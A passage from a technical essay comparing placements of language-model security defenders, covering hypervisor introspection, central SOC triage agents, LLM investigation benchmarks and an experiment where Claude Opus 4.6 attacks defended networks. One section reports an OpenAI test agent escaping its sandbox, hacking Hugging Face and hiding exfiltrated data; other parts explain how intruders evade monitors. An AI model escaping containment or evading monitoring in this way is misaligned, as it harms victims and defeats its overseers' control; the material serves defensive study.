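Advocates have extended the argument well beyond the battlefield. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023) argues that autonomous defenders must replace human-based defence as automated systems spread through society. It calls the agent (AICA) "a doer, not merely a watcher". In *Hephaestus* (2026), a position paper without experiments, Li, Zhao and colleagues expect "resilient agent legions" to replace fixed perimeters.

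Of the three premises, only lost communications bears directly on where the model should run. The certainty of intrusion is a reason to look inside the host, which a sensor can do. The shortage of experts is a reason to let software act on its own, but a central agent with administrator access can do that too. Offices are also short of experts at night, and Florian Roth's observation that approval can take an hour applies there too, but neither problem requires a model on every machine.

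Office and cloud networks usually have working links. Boboila and colleagues' defender collects records from Windows computers, network sensors and industrial equipment in one central store. A message typically crosses such a network in milliseconds, while a language model takes seconds to answer, so moving the model onto the host saves very little time. If an office server stops sending records, that is a warning, and the defender can cut the server off at a firewall. A gap in the records is normal for a vehicle that keeps radio silence, so it doesn't provide the same warning.

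A model running outside a host may be unable to protect it when the host is a laptop away from the network, when an intruder blocks the host's reports, or when the model's provider has an outage. BlueSTAR handles provider outages without putting a language model on each host. It uses fixed rules that handle known attacks and keep responding when the language model is unavailable, including when the provider's model refuses to process attack material.

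The volume of data is a better reason to embed models in an office. Boboila and colleagues found that raw logs reached the central store 3.7 times faster than the best model they tested could read them. Models on separate hosts could in principle divide up the reading, but that would make it harder to connect events on different machines. It also would not fix the model's poor accuracy on raw logs, where only 3.8% of what it flagged was correct. Boboila and colleagues instead use ordinary software to reduce the logs to a short list of suspicious findings, which the model then reads.

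The argument is much stronger for ships, drones and remote sites. Argonne National Laboratory lists power grids, autonomous vehicles, automated laboratories, and undersea and deep-space craft as promising settings for Descartes, its successor to the AICA prototype. A power station normally has a reliable connection and needs a local defender mainly for emergencies, whereas a spacecraft near Mars may wait between 6 and 44 minutes for a reply even with a perfect connection, because of the distance.

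The places that most need a local defender are often the worst equipped to run one. The AICA report notes that agents at fixed sites should have enough power, processing capacity and connectivity, while those on mobile platforms will be short of all three. Prieto and Blakely suggest a compromise in which a large central AI prepares compact instructions for small agents on individual devices. If the link failed, a small agent could keep using the instructions it had, but it would have no new ones for an unfamiliar attack.

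Even where communications fail, the argument supports putting a model on the vehicle, but not on every computer in it. A ship could carry one separate defence computer that receives records from all the others over the ship's wiring, which would still work if the ship's radio were jammed. Kott and colleagues allow for a similar design, in which a master agent makes the decisions while simple scripts on the other computers send it data and carry out its commands. They also describe a network of equal agents, which requires more coordination but has no single machine whose loss would disable the whole defence.

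## The case for sensors inside and the model outside

A ship's defence computer that receives records from every other computer on board is a small-scale central monitor. The sensors stay on the protected machines, where they can observe the most, and the model runs on another machine, which an intruder would have to break into separately. The reasoning for this arrangement predates language models.

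### The trade-off between visibility and isolation

Garfinkel and Rosenblum distinguish two ways to defeat an intrusion detector. An intruder can evade it by disguising the attack, or attack the detector itself by shutting it down or corrupting it. Evasion is harder when the detector has good visibility, meaning it can observe much of the protected system's state and activity. Attacking the detector is harder when it has good isolation, meaning someone who takes over the system cannot easily reach it. A detector on the host can observe more of the system than one on the network but is less isolated from it, so it is harder to evade and easier to attack.

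Garfinkel and Rosenblum's solution relies on virtual machines. A layer of software called the hypervisor runs beneath the virtual machines and divides the computer's hardware among them. The operating system inside each virtual machine is called the guest. Garfinkel and Rosenblum put the detector outside the guest and used the hypervisor to examine the guest from there, a technique they named virtual machine introspection.

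The technique depends on three properties of the hypervisor. Isolation means software in a virtual machine cannot alter the hypervisor or another virtual machine, so even an intruder who controls the guest's kernel cannot tamper with the detector. Inspection means the hypervisor can read the guest's entire memory, its disk and its processor state. Interposition means certain operations have to go through the hypervisor, which can alert the detector or block them. If the detector crashes, the hypervisor can pause the guest, so the detector can fail closed without disconnecting any other machine.

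All this assumes that the intruder cannot break the hypervisor. Garfinkel and Rosenblum argued that a hypervisor is simple enough to build correctly, and cited two research examples of roughly 30,000 lines of code each. Bauman, Ayoade and Lin (2015), in *A Survey on Hypervisor-Based Monitoring*, note that Xen, a widely used hypervisor, has less than a twelfth as much code as the Linux kernel. Less code usually means fewer flaws, but a single serious flaw would expose every guest on the machine.

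### The semantic gap

The hypervisor can read everything, but only as raw bytes. Nothing in those bytes marks where one program ends and another begins, or which bytes belong to a file. Researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between this raw data and the files, programs and accounts a defender wants to know about.

To list the running programs, for example, the detector has to follow a chain of records in the guest's memory. Linux keeps one record for each program, and each record contains the address of the next. The detector needs the address of the first record and the position of the program's name within each record. It also has to convert the guest's memory addresses into the hardware's. A different version of the kernel may arrange the records differently, and the detector then needs new instructions.

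Garfinkel and Rosenblum adapted *crash*, a tool engineers use to examine a Linux kernel's memory after a failure. Of the 64 systems that Bauman and colleagues reviewed, 33 instead relied on people to work out the memory layout by hand, which is impractical for an organisation with many operating systems. Twelve used a program or a modified kernel inside the guest to pass information out. This avoids the need to interpret raw memory from outside, but may give the intruder something to tamper with. More recently, *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) applied machine learning to interpreting memory, starting with that of a common remote-login program.

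An intruder can exploit the detector's assumptions about the guest. The kernel uses a table to find the code for each service it offers to programs, and rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence) often alter this table. A detector can check the table for changes, but the intruder can build a second table and redirect the kernel to it. The detector then keeps checking the original, which the kernel no longer uses.

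Reconstruction also gives defenders a new way to find hidden malware. *Stealthy Malware Detection Through VMM-Based “Out-of-the-Box” Semantic View Reconstruction* (Jiang, Wang and Xu, 2007) describes a system that lists a guest's files and programs from both inside and outside the guest. Anything that appears only on the outside list is being hidden inside the guest. The system could also run ordinary antivirus products from outside the guest, where malware could not switch them off.

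### What Livewire caught

Garfinkel and Rosenblum tested their idea with a prototype called Livewire, which used a modified version of the VMware hypervisor. They wrote six policies, five of them in under 50 lines of code, and tried them on publicly available rootkits, backdoors, Trojan horses, network eavesdropping tools and a worm. Four of the policies ran at intervals, and the other two ran only when the hypervisor reported a relevant event.

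| Policy | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lie detector | Compares what the guest reports about itself with what its memory contains | Caught the rootkits, all of which could hide programs |
| Program integrity | Checks the code of running programs for changes | Caught two rootkits that had replaced system services |
| Signature scan | Searches all memory for text from known malware | Caught every attack for which it had a signature, often before the malware ran |
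| Raw socket detector | Looks for programs with low-level network access | Caught two stealthy backdoors |
| Memory enforcer | Stops the guest if anything tries to change protected kernel memory | Blocked every kernel backdoor |
| Network card enforcer | Prevents the network card from capturing other machines' traffic | Blocked the eavesdropping tools |

Garfinkel and Rosenblum describe no attack that got past all six policies. But the attacks were already public, and the signature scan worked only on attacks known in advance. It also raised false alarms at first, because some signatures were too general for a search of all memory. The other policies mostly look for tampering or unusual network access, and many successful intrusions involve neither. In the invented intrusion, an ordinary program uses a valid key to log in to the database server. Unless Livewire had a signature for that program,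 it would probably miss the whole attack.

The two event-driven policies caused no measurable slowdown while nothing triggered them. The other four slowed a file-copying test, generally by less as their checks became less frequent, but infrequent checks give an intruder more time to act and clean up in between. Garfinkel and Rosenblum avoided monitoring very frequent events, such as every request a program makes to the kernel, because interrupting the guest each time could slow it considerably.

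### Sensors on the host, model in the centre

Introspection is still in use. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), researchers often observe from outside because software in the guest cannot easily detect the monitoring. However, the defender needs access to the hypervisor. Many laptops do not run under one, and when a company rents virtual machines, the cloud provider usually controls the hypervisor.

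The original technique does not work on some newer cloud machines, called "confidential" virtual machines. Their hardware blocks even the hypervisor from reading the machine's memory, to protect customers from a dishonest or compromised provider. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) restores introspection on Arm processors by putting the detector in a small trusted component that manages these machines. The detector sets its own scanning times, so a malicious hypervisor cannot warn an intruder to hide. In a test on a simulated processor, it found programs hidden by a real rootkit.

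The more common arrangement today gives up some isolation. Sensors run on the hosts as ordinary security software and send records to a central store. They describe events in terms of programs, files and accounts, so there is no semantic gap and a language model can read the records. An intruder who takes over a host can tamper with its sensor, but not directly with the model.

One example is Google's Triage and Investigation Agent, which had investigated more than 5 million alerts by June 2026, according to TechInformed's *Google’s SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*. Suppose the invented company uses it. The sensor on the web server records the web software starting an unfamiliar program and sends the record to the central store, where a rule raises an alert.

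According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the agent waits five minutes by default so that late records can arrive. It then makes an initial assessment and stops there if it classifies the alert as low risk. Otherwise, it looks up the program's file and network addresses in a database of known threats, checks when they first appeared in the organisation, and works out which program started which. It uses the results to plan further searches, one of which might find the login from the web server to the database server. Finally, it gives a verdict of true or false positive, a confidence level and an explanation. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and at most 20 minutes.

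The verdict can trigger a response. Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases* describes an example playbook that isolates a host automatically if the verdict is "malicious" but only asks for a review if it is "suspicious". Microsoft offers a similar agent that closes false alarms itself and leaves real threats for an analyst. An agent that can close alerts can do serious harm without access to the hosts, because analysts may never look at a closed alert again.

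### How well the agents investigate

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of investigation. They replayed four days of recorded activity through a working log store and selected 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. They then had GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, investigate the alerts using five common ways of organising the work. Even the best method dismissed 40% of the attack alerts.

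The model treated empty search results as evidence that nothing was wrong, which was a major problem. One method dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Asking the model to review its own work made the results worse. In one method, the review corrected 25 decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. One gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. Another challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a judge either decides or asks for more evidence. The judge may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or if the search for evidence has been thorough. In one case, the first agent was 95% confident that seven successful logins to a mail account within three minutes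 were an attack. The challenger pointed out that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, and the judge closed the alert.

AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, or roughly $1,100 a day for 10,000 alerts.

AIDA did much better than the other methods, but the attack was easy to detect. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no false alarms in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts without a language model, slightly more than AIDA did. Only five attack alerts came from stages other than web scanning, and AIDA missed four of them. AIDA did better on a second recording, which included password cracking and data theft, catching 19 of 20 attack alerts. These results are stronger evidence for AIDA's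 way of organising an investigation than for a central agent's ability to find a stealthy intruder.

### Why put the model outside

Bauman and colleagues summarise any security monitor in a formula:

M(S, P) → {True, False}

The mechanism M judges whether the system's state S satisfies the policy P, and returns True if it does. An intruder who controls a host can attack all three parts of a monitor running there by switching off M, feeding it false data about S or changing the rules in P. With a central monitor, M is the agent and P is its rules and instructions, and both are on another machine. An intruder on the database server can interfere with the data the server sends from then on, but cannot rewrite the agent's instructions or delete records the server has already sent, unless the stolen credentials also give access to the central systems.

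A central model can also connect events on different hosts and compare one host with another. A program that appears on one machine out of 5,000 is more suspicious than one that appears on all of them, but an agent confined to that machine can't tell how common the program is.

The third advantage is that the operator can replace the model without changing the hosts. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with six different models using the same log store and search tools. A company could test a new model against the old one on last month's records and switch only if the new one did better. It could also have the new model re-examine old alerts. Replacing an embedded model would mean updating every host, including those with little memory to spare.

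### Records from a captured host

The main weakness is that the model's data still comes from the host. An intruder with administrator rights can stop the sensor, alter the logs it reads or make it send false records, and the model may then produce wrong results even if its analysis is sound.

The defender has some protection against tampering. The intruder on the web server starts with limited rights, so the sensor will probably send a record of the unfamiliar program before the intruder can interfere. Other machines also record parts of the attack. The database server logs the key's use, and a firewall logs the transfer out of the network. An intruder would have to falsify all these records consistently, which is much harder than falsifying one. This applies the principle of Livewire's lie detector to a whole network.

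But the agent has to make the comparison, and the agents that Tsegai and colleagues studied often stopped when a search returned nothing. An intruder who suppresses records would cause this kind of empty result. AIDA's stricter rule for closing alerts helps when records are missing, but it offers less protection against convincing forgeries, since a false record of a scheduled update would count as evidence of harmless activity. An organisation that controls its own hypervisors could use introspection to check what the sensors report on its most important servers.

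### Delays and lost connections

The network adds very little delay. With Google's default settings, a verdict arrives about six minutes after the alert, and five of those minutes are a deliberate wait for evidence. That is slightly less than the eight minutes Elastic measured between infection and the use of stolen credentials, but far too slow for the 27-second intrusion CrowdStrike recorded. With a shorter wait, the model would judge some alerts before all the evidence arrived. Defenders can instead leave urgent, clear-cut decisions to fixed rules in the EDR software on each host and use the central model for ambiguous cases.

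The same division of labour helps when the connection fails. On May 29, 2025, a software flaw deleted network routes inside the cloud service of SentinelOne (2025), a company that sells EDR software. Customers could not use the central console for about six hours. According to the company, the software on their hosts continued to protect them and no security data was lost, although the backlog of records took until the next morning to clear. A central agent would have had little new data to analyse during the outage.

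Failures that nobody notices are more dangerous. In September 2024, a bug in one of Microsoft's monitoring agents disrupted log uploads, and the company lost several weeks of some customers' security logs, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. A model searching those logs later would have found nothing. Sensors can reduce this risk by keeping a local copy until the central store confirms receipt, and the store can raise an alert when a host stops sending logs.

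### Where the records go

Security records can reveal who works at an organisation, which programs they use and sometimes what they write. Microsoft's agent, for example, needs permission to read the content of emails to assess reports of phishing. If the log store or the model belongs to an outside provider, the provider receives this information too.

Some governments consider this a security risk. Reuters' *Beijing tells firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software, sources say* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities told domestic companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen US and Israeli firms. Fox Business' *China bans dozen US and Israeli cybersecurity firms over national security concerns* reports that officials worried the software could collect sensitive data and send it abroad.

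Records must leave the host to reach a central monitor, but they can stay inside the organisation if it runs both the log store and the model itself. An embedded agent also sends data to a provider if it calls a hosted model. The evidence that smaller models can do the work is encouraging but limited. On 300 of the alerts, AIDA performed equally well with GPT-4.1 and with Qwen3.5 9B, a freely downloadable model with 9 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, that model takes up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a single large graphics processor. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) also reports perfect results from a locally run model, but on only six invented alerts.

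Four other downloadable models, including one with 120 billion parameters, did much worse than Qwen in the AIDA test, so an organisation cannot judge a model by its size. It would need to test candidates on its own past alerts, including those from attacks quieter than a web scan. A completely disconnected installation would also lose access to online threat databases, though Hammar and colleagues' agent did only slightly worse without them.

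## What each placement can and cannot see

Each placement would record a different part of the invented intrusion. The table below assumes that the filter at the edge of the company's network cannot decrypt traffic, and that each server has its own agent, which does not share its records. The monitor beneath the operating system works through the hypervisor, like Garfinkel and Rosenblum's Livewire. The central monitor receives records from sensors on both servers and from the firewall.

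| Step | External filter | Embedded agent | Monitor beneath the operating system | Central monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The malicious request reaches the web server | Source, time and size, but not the content | The web software's own log of the request | The decrypted request in memory, if a check happens at that moment | The web server's log and the firewall's |
| The web software starts the intruder's program | Nothing | The program, its account and what started it | The program, even if it hides, unless it exits between checks | The sensor's record, and whether any other host has run the program |
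| The program reads the login key | Nothing | The file access, if the agent logs reads | Nothing, unless it intercepts file access, which slows the server | The file access, if the sensor logs and sends it |
| The program logs in to the database server | Nothing, because the traffic is internal | An outgoing connection on one server and a valid login on the other | A connection on each server, but not whether the login is legitimate | Both ends of the login, and whether the key has come from that machine before |
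| The program copies the records | Nothing | Queries or file reads by a valid account | Disk and memory activity with no clear purpose | The same queries or file reads, with past activity for comparison |
| The records leave the network | Destination, time and volume, but not the content | The program responsible and the destination | The connection, and perhaps the data before encryption | The program from the host's records and the volume from the firewall's |
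| Largest gap | Everything between the two servers | Patterns across several hosts | The meaning of ordinary-looking activity | Anything the sensors do not record or send |

The central monitor has the fullest column because of its data sources. An embedded agent allowed to search the log store would have the same records, while a central monitor without host sensors would see little more than the filter does.

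### Encrypted traffic

Most websites encrypt their traffic. The customer's browser and the web server agree on a secret key at the start of each connection. A filter between them that lacks the key cannot read the malicious request, so it cannot apply content rules such as the Core Rule Set. The filter can still record both addresses, the port, the time and size of every packet, and the total volume in each direction. In the last step of the intrusion, that may be enough to show that the database server sent several gigabytes to an address it had never contacted before, but it would not show whether the data was customer records or a backup.

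Packet sizes and timing can reveal a lot about encrypted traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which deals with unauthorised AI agents on company computers, collects results on such traffic between users and language models. One technique reconstructed 27% of the models' responses and inferred the topic of 53%. Another, AgentPrint, identified which agent had produced a traffic recording, with an F1 score of 0.866. But these methods pick out long exchanges with a characteristic pattern. A web exploit may be a single short request of the same size as a harmless one, so these results are weak evidence that a filter could find it.

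The company could instead let the filter decrypt traffic. This is fairly simple for incoming traffic, because the company owns the web server's certificate and private key and can install them on the filter. The customer's connection then ends at the filter, which inspects the request and opens a second connection to the server. For outgoing traffic, the filter has to impersonate every outside site, and each machine in the company has to trust certificates that the filter issues. Some programs accept only one specific certificate and stop working when the filter presents its own, so the company has to exempt them, and the filter can't read their traffic.

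Decryption also takes processor time on every connection, and it puts passwords and customer data in readable form on one device, which makes that device a more valuable target. Even with decryption, the filter cannot read stolen records that an intruder has encrypted before sending. It could block data it cannot read, but that would also block some legitimate transfers.

### When a filter and a host read traffic differently

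A filter can misread even unencrypted traffic. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) gave the first full account of the problem. A long message crosses the network as a series of numbered packets, which may arrive late, out of order or twice. The receiving host reassembles them, and a monitor has to do so in exactly the same way to recover the same message.

An intruder can make a network monitor reassemble a different request from the one the web server receives. Every packet carries a counter that each router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. Suppose there is one router between the monitor and the server. The intruder first sends a harmless piece of text with a counter that will reach zero at that router, then sends a malicious piece with the same position number and a normal counter. The monitor receives both.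 If it keeps the first and ignores the second as a repeat, it reassembles a harmless request, but only the malicious piece reaches the server.

Ptacek and Newsham used the term "insertion" for an attack in which the intruder sends data that only the monitor accepts. In evasion, the monitor discards a packet that the host accepts. Operating systems also differ in which data they keep when two pieces overlap, so the correct reading depends on the receiving host. Ptacek and Newsham tested four commercial detectors and found all of them vulnerable.

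An inline filter can remove much of this ambiguity by reassembling the message itself and forwarding one clean version. A decrypting filter does so anyway, since it ends one connection and opens another. But a web request inside the message can still be ambiguous, because it can specify its length in two contradictory ways. If the filter uses one length and the web server uses the other, the server may treat text that the filter took for the body of a harmless request as a second request, which the filter never checked. An agent on the web server has an advantage here because it can record what the software did with the request.

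### What host records leave out

Host sensors record only certain kinds of event. Sysmon, a Microsoft tool for Windows, logs program starts, network connections and, if the operator turns this on, domain-name lookups and the program that made each one. *Detecting Shadow AI* suggests combining these records to flag a program that looks up the address of a language-model service and then starts a command shell. This rule could catch an agent that runs too briefly for a periodic scan to find, but Sysmon would not show how the agent was installed or configured. The host's security software may not be able to monitor agents at all if they run in the cloud, or inside a virtual machine or container on the same computer.

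A captured host may send false records, and gaps are common even without tampering. *SherAgent* (2026) identifies missing log data as one of the main causes of failed investigations and describes a language-model investigator that bridges some gaps using command lines and file paths. For instance, if the record connecting two programs is missing, the model may still link them through an unusual folder name that appears in both command lines. A tool that relies on an unbroken chain of records cannot do this, but the link is an inference, and an intruder could plant a misleading one.

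An agent on a single host also cannot detect a pattern spread across many hosts. If someone tries one common password on each of 500 machines, each machine's agent records one failed login, which is not enough to justify an alert. The attack is obvious when those records are collected in a central store.

Combining different kinds of record can matter as much as combining records from different hosts. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) gives the example of a web request that contains a command to print a file of account names. The application log shows that the request arrived and that the server answered with a success code, but not whether the command ran. The host's audit log shows that it did. The network recording shows that the reply contained what look like account records. An analyst needs all three to establish that the attacker got the data.

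Such records are hard to match because they use different names and time precision, one web request can cause many kernel events, and address translation can make the same connection appear under different addresses in different logs. Wang and colleagues solved this by adding software to their test applications that recorded extra identifiers. Without such identifiers, a company's central monitor would receive more ambiguous evidence than the table suggests.

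Misuse of a valid login is hard to detect from any placement. When an intruder uses an engineer's key to log in from the web server, the database server accurately records a successful login by an authorised account. The best clue is the key's history, but this doesn't help if the engineer's own maintenance script uses the key from the web server every night. Facts that would settle whether the login was legitimate, such as whether the engineer was working at the time, may not be in any log.

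### How much a language model can read

Good records are of limited use if the model cannot read them all. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave each model up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, enough for about 1,000 lines of raw host logs. One of their Windows recordings contained 1,782,760 lines from three minutes of activity:

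1,782,760 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1,783 calls to the model

Anand and colleagues considered raw Windows logs impractical for a language model, so they used ordinary software to turn each recording into a list of relationships, such as one program starting another or writing to a file. This shortened the three-minute recording of a single machine to 3,189 lines, which fit into eight model calls. The two Gemini models in the test could read up to a million tokens at once, but their results stayed roughly the same when each call included four times as much text.

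The alternative is to let the model search a database and read only the results, as Google's central agent does. The model then has to choose the right queries, and there can be many places to look. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of investigation in an environment in Microsoft's cloud with 57 log tables.

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests whether models can find attacks in a database without hints. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives models unverified leads to follow and varies which logs are available.

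| Test | Task and data | Result | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | Find attacks in host logs from 51 scenarios; five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | On public recordings, all five caught all 5 attacks in the alert task, but flagged 8–80% of harmless log portions | Treating odd names as proof of an attack |
| Chona and colleagues | Find malicious events among 75,000–135,000 Windows records; five models | Best, Claude Opus 4.6: 3.8% of malicious events flagged | Leaving most malicious events unflagged |
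| Wang and colleagues, *APTInvestBench* | Investigate 370 cases under seven logging conditions; eleven models | Enough evidence found for 44.3% of the attack actions that the logs could show | Leaving evidence out of the final report |
| Wang and colleagues, *SecLog-Bench* | Judge how far an attack got from 216 prepared sets of evidence; eight models | Best: 44.4% correct, where guessing gives 25% | Reaching the right answer by faulty reasoning |

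The 3.8% probably makes the models look worse than they are, because they had to submit the exact time of each malicious event, and an analyst can often uncover an attack from a handful of events. To pass, a model had to find half the malicious events for every tactic that the attackers used. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that score for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models for none. The security company Simbian, which developed the benchmark, later tested eleven models in more than 880 runs, with 50 searches allowed per hunt. None passed, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. Simbian sells security software, so it has an interest in showing that a model alone is not enough. Still, its benchmark is much closer to an analyst's job than CyberSOCEval, a multiple-choice test that SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* describes as turning defenders'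 tasks into exams.

*APTInvestBench* is the most useful of the four for questions of placement, because it separates what the logs contain from what the model does with them. When the logs held enough evidence of an attack action, the models found that evidence about 44% of the time and cited it properly in their reports 25% of the time. Better sensors would not have helped with the other 75%, since the evidence was already in the logs. Moving a model to where it can see more therefore brings only part of the benefit that the table of the intrusion might suggest, at least with models like these.

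Anand and colleagues found that in 18 of the 19 false alarms shared by at least four models, the models relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a harmless scheduled task called "clear_logs" as the most incriminating evidence. An intruder who chose dull names would presumably attract less attention, but none of the scenarios included an attempt to deceive the model.

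Some of these errors look fixable. Another 350 false alarms each came from only one or two models, so an operator could discard many of them by comparing several models' verdicts. Anand and colleagues also raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score for finding stolen data from 0.12 to 0.62 by giving it more specific instructions, which described the behaviour to look for and ruled out common harmless cases. Smaller models often did as well as larger ones, which makes running a model on the host itself more promising.

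The results also fit the difficulty with valid logins. On the public recordings, GPT-5 found both cases of data theft without a false alarm, but only 1 of the 19 connections that an attacker used to move to another machine. The best model found 7 of the 19 and raised 30 false alarms. These numbers are small because each set of recordings had at most five attack scenarios per task.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 from early 2026. All three are well behind the best models of December 2026, so these scores are better evidence of what kinds of mistakes to look for than of how often current models make them.

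### How Hugging Face noticed an intruder

In July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack resembled the invented intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset made the company's processing software run the intruder's code. The intruder then collected credentials and used them to move into several internal clusters of machines over a weekend.

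Hugging Face credits its detection of the intrusion to a language model that separates real signals from everyday noise in security records. The company says a combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. In this central arrangement, the system combined signals from running workloads with others from the security log store, according to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*. But the system did not raise the alert's severity or page the staff on call, which delayed the response.

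Traffic alone would have been weaker evidence. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the output of the intruding agent's commands left through the company's own public interface and through datasets that the agent controlled. Such transfers look normal on a site where customers upload and download datasets all day. The agent had also split up and encrypted many of its payloads, so even a filter that decrypted the connection could not have read them.

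Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's description of correlating thousands of weak signals from several systems, with the successful route hidden among thousands of failed attempts. Hugging Face's investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. They matched the agent's own logs, recovered from an outside machine it had taken over, with records from the company's dataset processors and public interface. Few victims will obtain the attacker's logs, so most investigations will be less complete.

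OpenAI also had evidence from its own monitoring tool, which raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced the alert to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI found out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when it asked the company to revoke some credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them in the attack, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

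## Which placements stopped attacks, and how fast

A defence can have good visibility and still stop nothing, as OpenAI's early alert about its own agents shows. The most direct evidence on which arrangements stop attacks comes from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who varied how the defending agents were arranged while keeping the attacker and the networks the same.

### The MHBench experiment

The experiment ran on MHBench, an open-source platform for building networks of virtual machines. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, running in a loop with ordinary hacking tools. It had its own machine inside the virtual network but no map of the network or passwords for the targets. Each target held one "flag", a unique piece of text in the administrator's folder, so taking a flag required administrator access to that host. Each session lasted 60 minutes.

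The smaller network, which resembles the invented company's, had two web servers and four database servers. The larger had 30 hosts, split evenly among web servers, employees' machines and database servers. In both, the attacker got in through a flaw that has been public since 2017, then used login keys stored on the web servers to reach other machines. A default password, "ubuntu", gave it administrator rights.

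The three defences were one agent for a single host on an important path, a separate agent for every host with no coordination between the agents, and one central agent with administrator access to every host. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran each defence with Opus 4.6 and with alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own hardware. The defenders did not know which flaws the attacker would exploit. They were told to fix known weaknesses, restrict access, watch for intruders and keep existing services running.

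In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Opus 4.6 as defender and the second is for alias2-mini.

| Network | Defended hosts | Flags taken | Minutes to first flag | Cost of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hosts | None | 6 | 29 | None |
| 6 hosts | One web server | 4 / 4 | 53 / 38 | $10.39 / $7.88 |
| 6 hosts | All, one agent each | 0 / 0 | No flag taken | $11 / $51 |
| 6 hosts | All, one central agent | 0 / 0 | No flag taken | $2.81 / $6.41 |
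| 30 hosts | None | 20 | 22 | None |
| 30 hosts | One web server | 18 / 18 | 34 / 47 | $2.10 / $11 |
| 30 hosts | One database server | 20 / 20 | 26 / 51 | $2.30 / $15 |
| 30 hosts | One employee's machine | 21 / 20 | 23 / 32 | $1.85 / $2.65 |
| 30 hosts | All, one agent each | 0 / 0 | No flag taken | $63 / $2.15 |
| 30 hosts | All, one central agent | 0 / 0 | No flag taken | $1.31 / $2.05 |

A single defended host delayed the first flag but saved few flags or none. Covering every host stopped the attacker completely, whether the defence used many agents or one. (The paper is inconsistent about the undefended times, giving 29 and 22 minutes in one place as the time of the first flag and in another as the time by which the attacker had taken them all.)

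The central agent also cost less. With Opus 4.6, it defended 30 hosts for $1.31, compared with $63 for thirty separate agents. Some saving is plausible because one agent can write a hardening script once and run it on every host. But the costs are too erratic to estimate how much, since six alias2-mini agents cost $51 and thirty cost $2.15.

### Why one defended host was not enough

With either model, the single agent on the small network secured its web server within 5 to 14 minutes. It restricted logins, added firewall rules and removed the web software's command shell. The attacker moved to the other web server, which had the same flaw and also held keys to all four databases, so securing one server did not protect the databases.

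In the large network, by contrast, each captured web server led to only one employee's machine. Cutting off one web server therefore saved only two flags, its own and that of the employee's machine behind it, and the attacker took 18 flags instead of 20. At that rate, a defender would have had to secure all ten web servers to bring the total to zero. The agent saved those two flags partly by mistake. It set the host's firewall to drop all incoming traffic before adding any exceptions, which locked out the agent as well as the attacker.

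The agent on the database server guarded a machine that the attacker never reached. Even without a defender, the attacker had failed to find the one route into the database zone, which ran through a management database. The paper is inconsistent about whether the agent was on that management database or an ordinary one. Either way, the experiment did not test a defender at a point that the attack had to pass through.

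A firewall between the web servers and the machines behind them would have been such a bottleneck and could have blocked logins with the stolen keys, but none of the defences included one. The failure of the single-host agents is therefore not evidence against external filters.

### Reach and residence

The thirty separate agents and the one central agent had the same total reach: all thirty hosts, with administrator rights on each. The agents that failed could each act on only one host. Reach therefore explains the results well. Whether a defender runs on the machine it protects does not seem to have mattered, because one agent working from a management machine did as well as an agent for every host.

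However, the experiment is a weak test of whether it helps to run a defender on the host it protects. Both full-coverage defences got perfect scores, so the experiment could not show any difference between them. It is also unclear whether any agent ran on the host it protected. In the instructions that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published, a defender connects to its host over the network with a login key and works there as an administrator.

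To separate the effects of reach (which machines an agent can act on) and residence (which machine it runs on), researchers would need to vary them independently. They could compare an agent running on one host with a remote agent that has rights only on that host. They could also compare the agent on the management machine with one that runs on a protected host and has logins to all the others. So far there is good evidence that reach matters, and none that residence adds anything when the network is working.

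### How much the zeros prove

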